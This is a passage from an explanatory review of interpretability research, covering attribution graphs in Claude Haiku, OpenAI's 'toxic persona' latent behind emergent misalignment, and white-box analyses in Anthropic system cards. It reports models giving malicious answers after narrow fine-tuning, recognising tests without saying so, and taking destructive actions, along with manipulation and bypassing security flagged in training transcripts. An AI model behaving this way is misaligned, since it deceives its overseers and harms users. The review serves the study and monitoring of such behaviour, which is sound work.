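To get a feature's share of the final output, the method takes the absolute values of these contributions and rescales them to add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If "Texas" has a share of 0.5 in the output "Austin", then "Dallas" gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through this path, plus its shares through any other paths. A feature that makes "Austin" less likely also gets a positive share, because the method uses absolute values. Ameisen and colleagues then keep only the most influential nodes, which typically shrinks the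 graph tenfold and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They read the texts that activated each feature and grouped similar features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed the "Texas" features.

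They then tested the graph in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence for an intermediate step, especially because Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. It is weaker evidence of how much the model normally depends on that step, because they inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation instead of removing them. Changing an activation from 5 to −5, for example, changes it twice as much as setting it to zero.

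### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples success cases and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, in one example graph, features supplied 80% of the input to the most important nodes and error nodes supplied the rest. But only 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt along paths containing only features. When they ablated features in the underlying model, the calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the ablation. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good one layer later, but the errors compounded over later layers.

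The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model had chosen 1945. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

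A transcoder can also produce the right outputs through a different computation from the model's. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this in a toy model whose computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged the change. This matters particularly for the Dallas example, where the number of steps is the main finding. The swap to California helps address this concern because Lindsey and colleagues performed it in Haiku rather than in the replacement model.

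Dataset examples also misled the researchers about individual features. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They corrected the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Testing every input this way would be impossible for a concept like refusal.

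### OpenAI's persona features

OpenAI studied a change in a model's behaviour instead of its response to a prompt. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then looked for the latents responsible, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.

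For each latent, they computed

Δ = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They averaged Δ over nine misaligned models and kept about 1,000 latents with large increases. Next, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

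Wang and colleagues needed a shortlist because they could not steer with all 2.1 million latents one by one, but a latent's rank on it was a poor guide to the effect of steering with that latent. They number the latents by their rank on Δ, and the final ten include numbers 340, 401 and 573 but none of the nine with the largest increases. The procedure would also miss a latent that contributed to misalignment by becoming less active.

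Latent 10 had the strongest effect. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent because morally dubious characters were usually speaking in the texts that activated it most. Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues chose the strongest ten of 1,000 latents by steering toward them, which probably exaggerates the effects of steering in that direction. Steering away is a separate check because it wasn't used to choose the latents, but it doesn't establish that latent 10's extra activity caused the fine-tuned models' bad answers. Setting the latent to zero in those models would test this more directly.

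The change in latent 10's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the kinds of advice and code that Wang and colleagues tested. As a control, the aligned models included ones trained on correct answers to the same questions. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the latent became noticeably more active at only 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues propose using such latents as an early warning, for which a latent must predict misalignment but need not cause it.

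Some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data were exceptions. They gave answers that the grader scored as misaligned, but latent 10 was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because those models were often incoherent. They also describe their study as a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the bad behaviour, a grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the cause was likely to be among the most noticeable changes.

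A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), adjusts Δ so that changes due only to the subject of the training data cancel out. Without this correction, a latent for medical vocabulary might rank highly because any training on health advice, good or bad, makes it more active. The study takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases for each subject, so it can also find latents that training has suppressed. It then selects latents by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mention topics such as harmful content, deception or refusal, so a latent that matters just as much but has a harmless-sounding description could be left out of the steering test.

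### Internal features in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "white-box" analyses, meaning measurements inside the model. These analyses cover destructive actions, attempts to hide wrongdoing, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

*Section 4b*, from an online summary of the card, describes a monitoring pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and tracked latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the intended task). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, the pipeline flagged transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile and found cases of manipulation and bypassing security. This is a sensible way to choose which transcripts to read.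 However, the number of flags is a poor measure of how common the behaviour is, because about 1% of activations would pass the threshold even if the model never misbehaved.

Anthropic also ran interventions, and *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering with positive-valence directions (those for pleasant emotional tone) increased destructive actions, while steering with negative-valence directions reduced them. Few people would have predicted this from the directions' labels.

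*Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the summary, reports the effects of inhibiting directions for awareness of tests and monitoring. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from its operator, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Its rates of misaligned behaviour remained below those of two unsteered earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That comparison is reassuring about the model's overall behaviour, but it doesn't establish that reduced awareness caused the change, which would take a comparison with random directions of the same size.

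The summary also reports signs of evaluation awareness in about 29% of test scenarios and suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide. This assumes that the measurement rarely misses awareness.

Also at Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. They used this method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They checked the findings with other methods, including changes to the prompts. Such checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding even if the description is false.

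In another test, which had a known answer, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents using the method did better than those using the baseline methods. This test is closer to discovering an unexpected feature than most comparisons of autoencoders with probes are, because the investigator does not start with the right concept.

Anthropic states in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". An active feature for wrongdoing would support the claim about awareness, but it would not show whether the feature makes such actions more or less likely.

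It is hard to find a decision that rested on any of these measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists the white-box analyses under the reliability of its alignment assessment, so they serve as a check on the behavioural tests. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a white-box section. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that borderline risk ratings still come down to an overall impression of a lot of data. If that is right, nobody outside the company can tell how much an internal measurement affected a rating.

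### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test the methods on other models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, several groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph method for small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues describe another group that studied emergent misalignment in open models and found a direction for it by subtracting average activations, without an autoencoder. Adding the direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models more aligned. This supports the idea that a single direction can control the behaviour, but it does not confirm anything about latent 10 in GPT-4o.

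Outsiders would need a commercial model's weights and its dictionary of features to check the claims about it. They could then try new prompts, compare each intervention with random ones of the same size, and count the prompts on which the method failed. They could also train a second dictionary to see whether the same features reappeared, since most of the top-ranked latents in GPT-2 had no counterpart after retraining. Anthropic's interactive graphs let readers examine the published examples but not repeat the interventions. Anthropic hires outside evaluators, but it ran most of the tests in the September card itself.

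### From a few behaviours to a general ranking

Even if all correct, the published results do not provide a list of a model's most important features, because each study starts from a particular behaviour and the ranking can change with the behaviour. Latent 10 had the strongest effect on misaligned answers in GPT-4o, but steering with it did not make the model more likely to pretend it had used a tool it didn't have. Steering with a latent for deception, which was not among the original ten, did make this pretence more likely.

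Relevance also depends on where in the text researchers measure it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet in which Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers tried inhibiting these features and activating a feature for "green" at different positions, but this affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

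Some relevant features are inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names can suppress the features for being unable to answer. The model answers a question about a well-known person partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive. An attribution graph normally leaves them out because it shows only active features.

A general ranking would also need a fixed list of features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder could split one important feature into many that each seem minor, without any change to the model.
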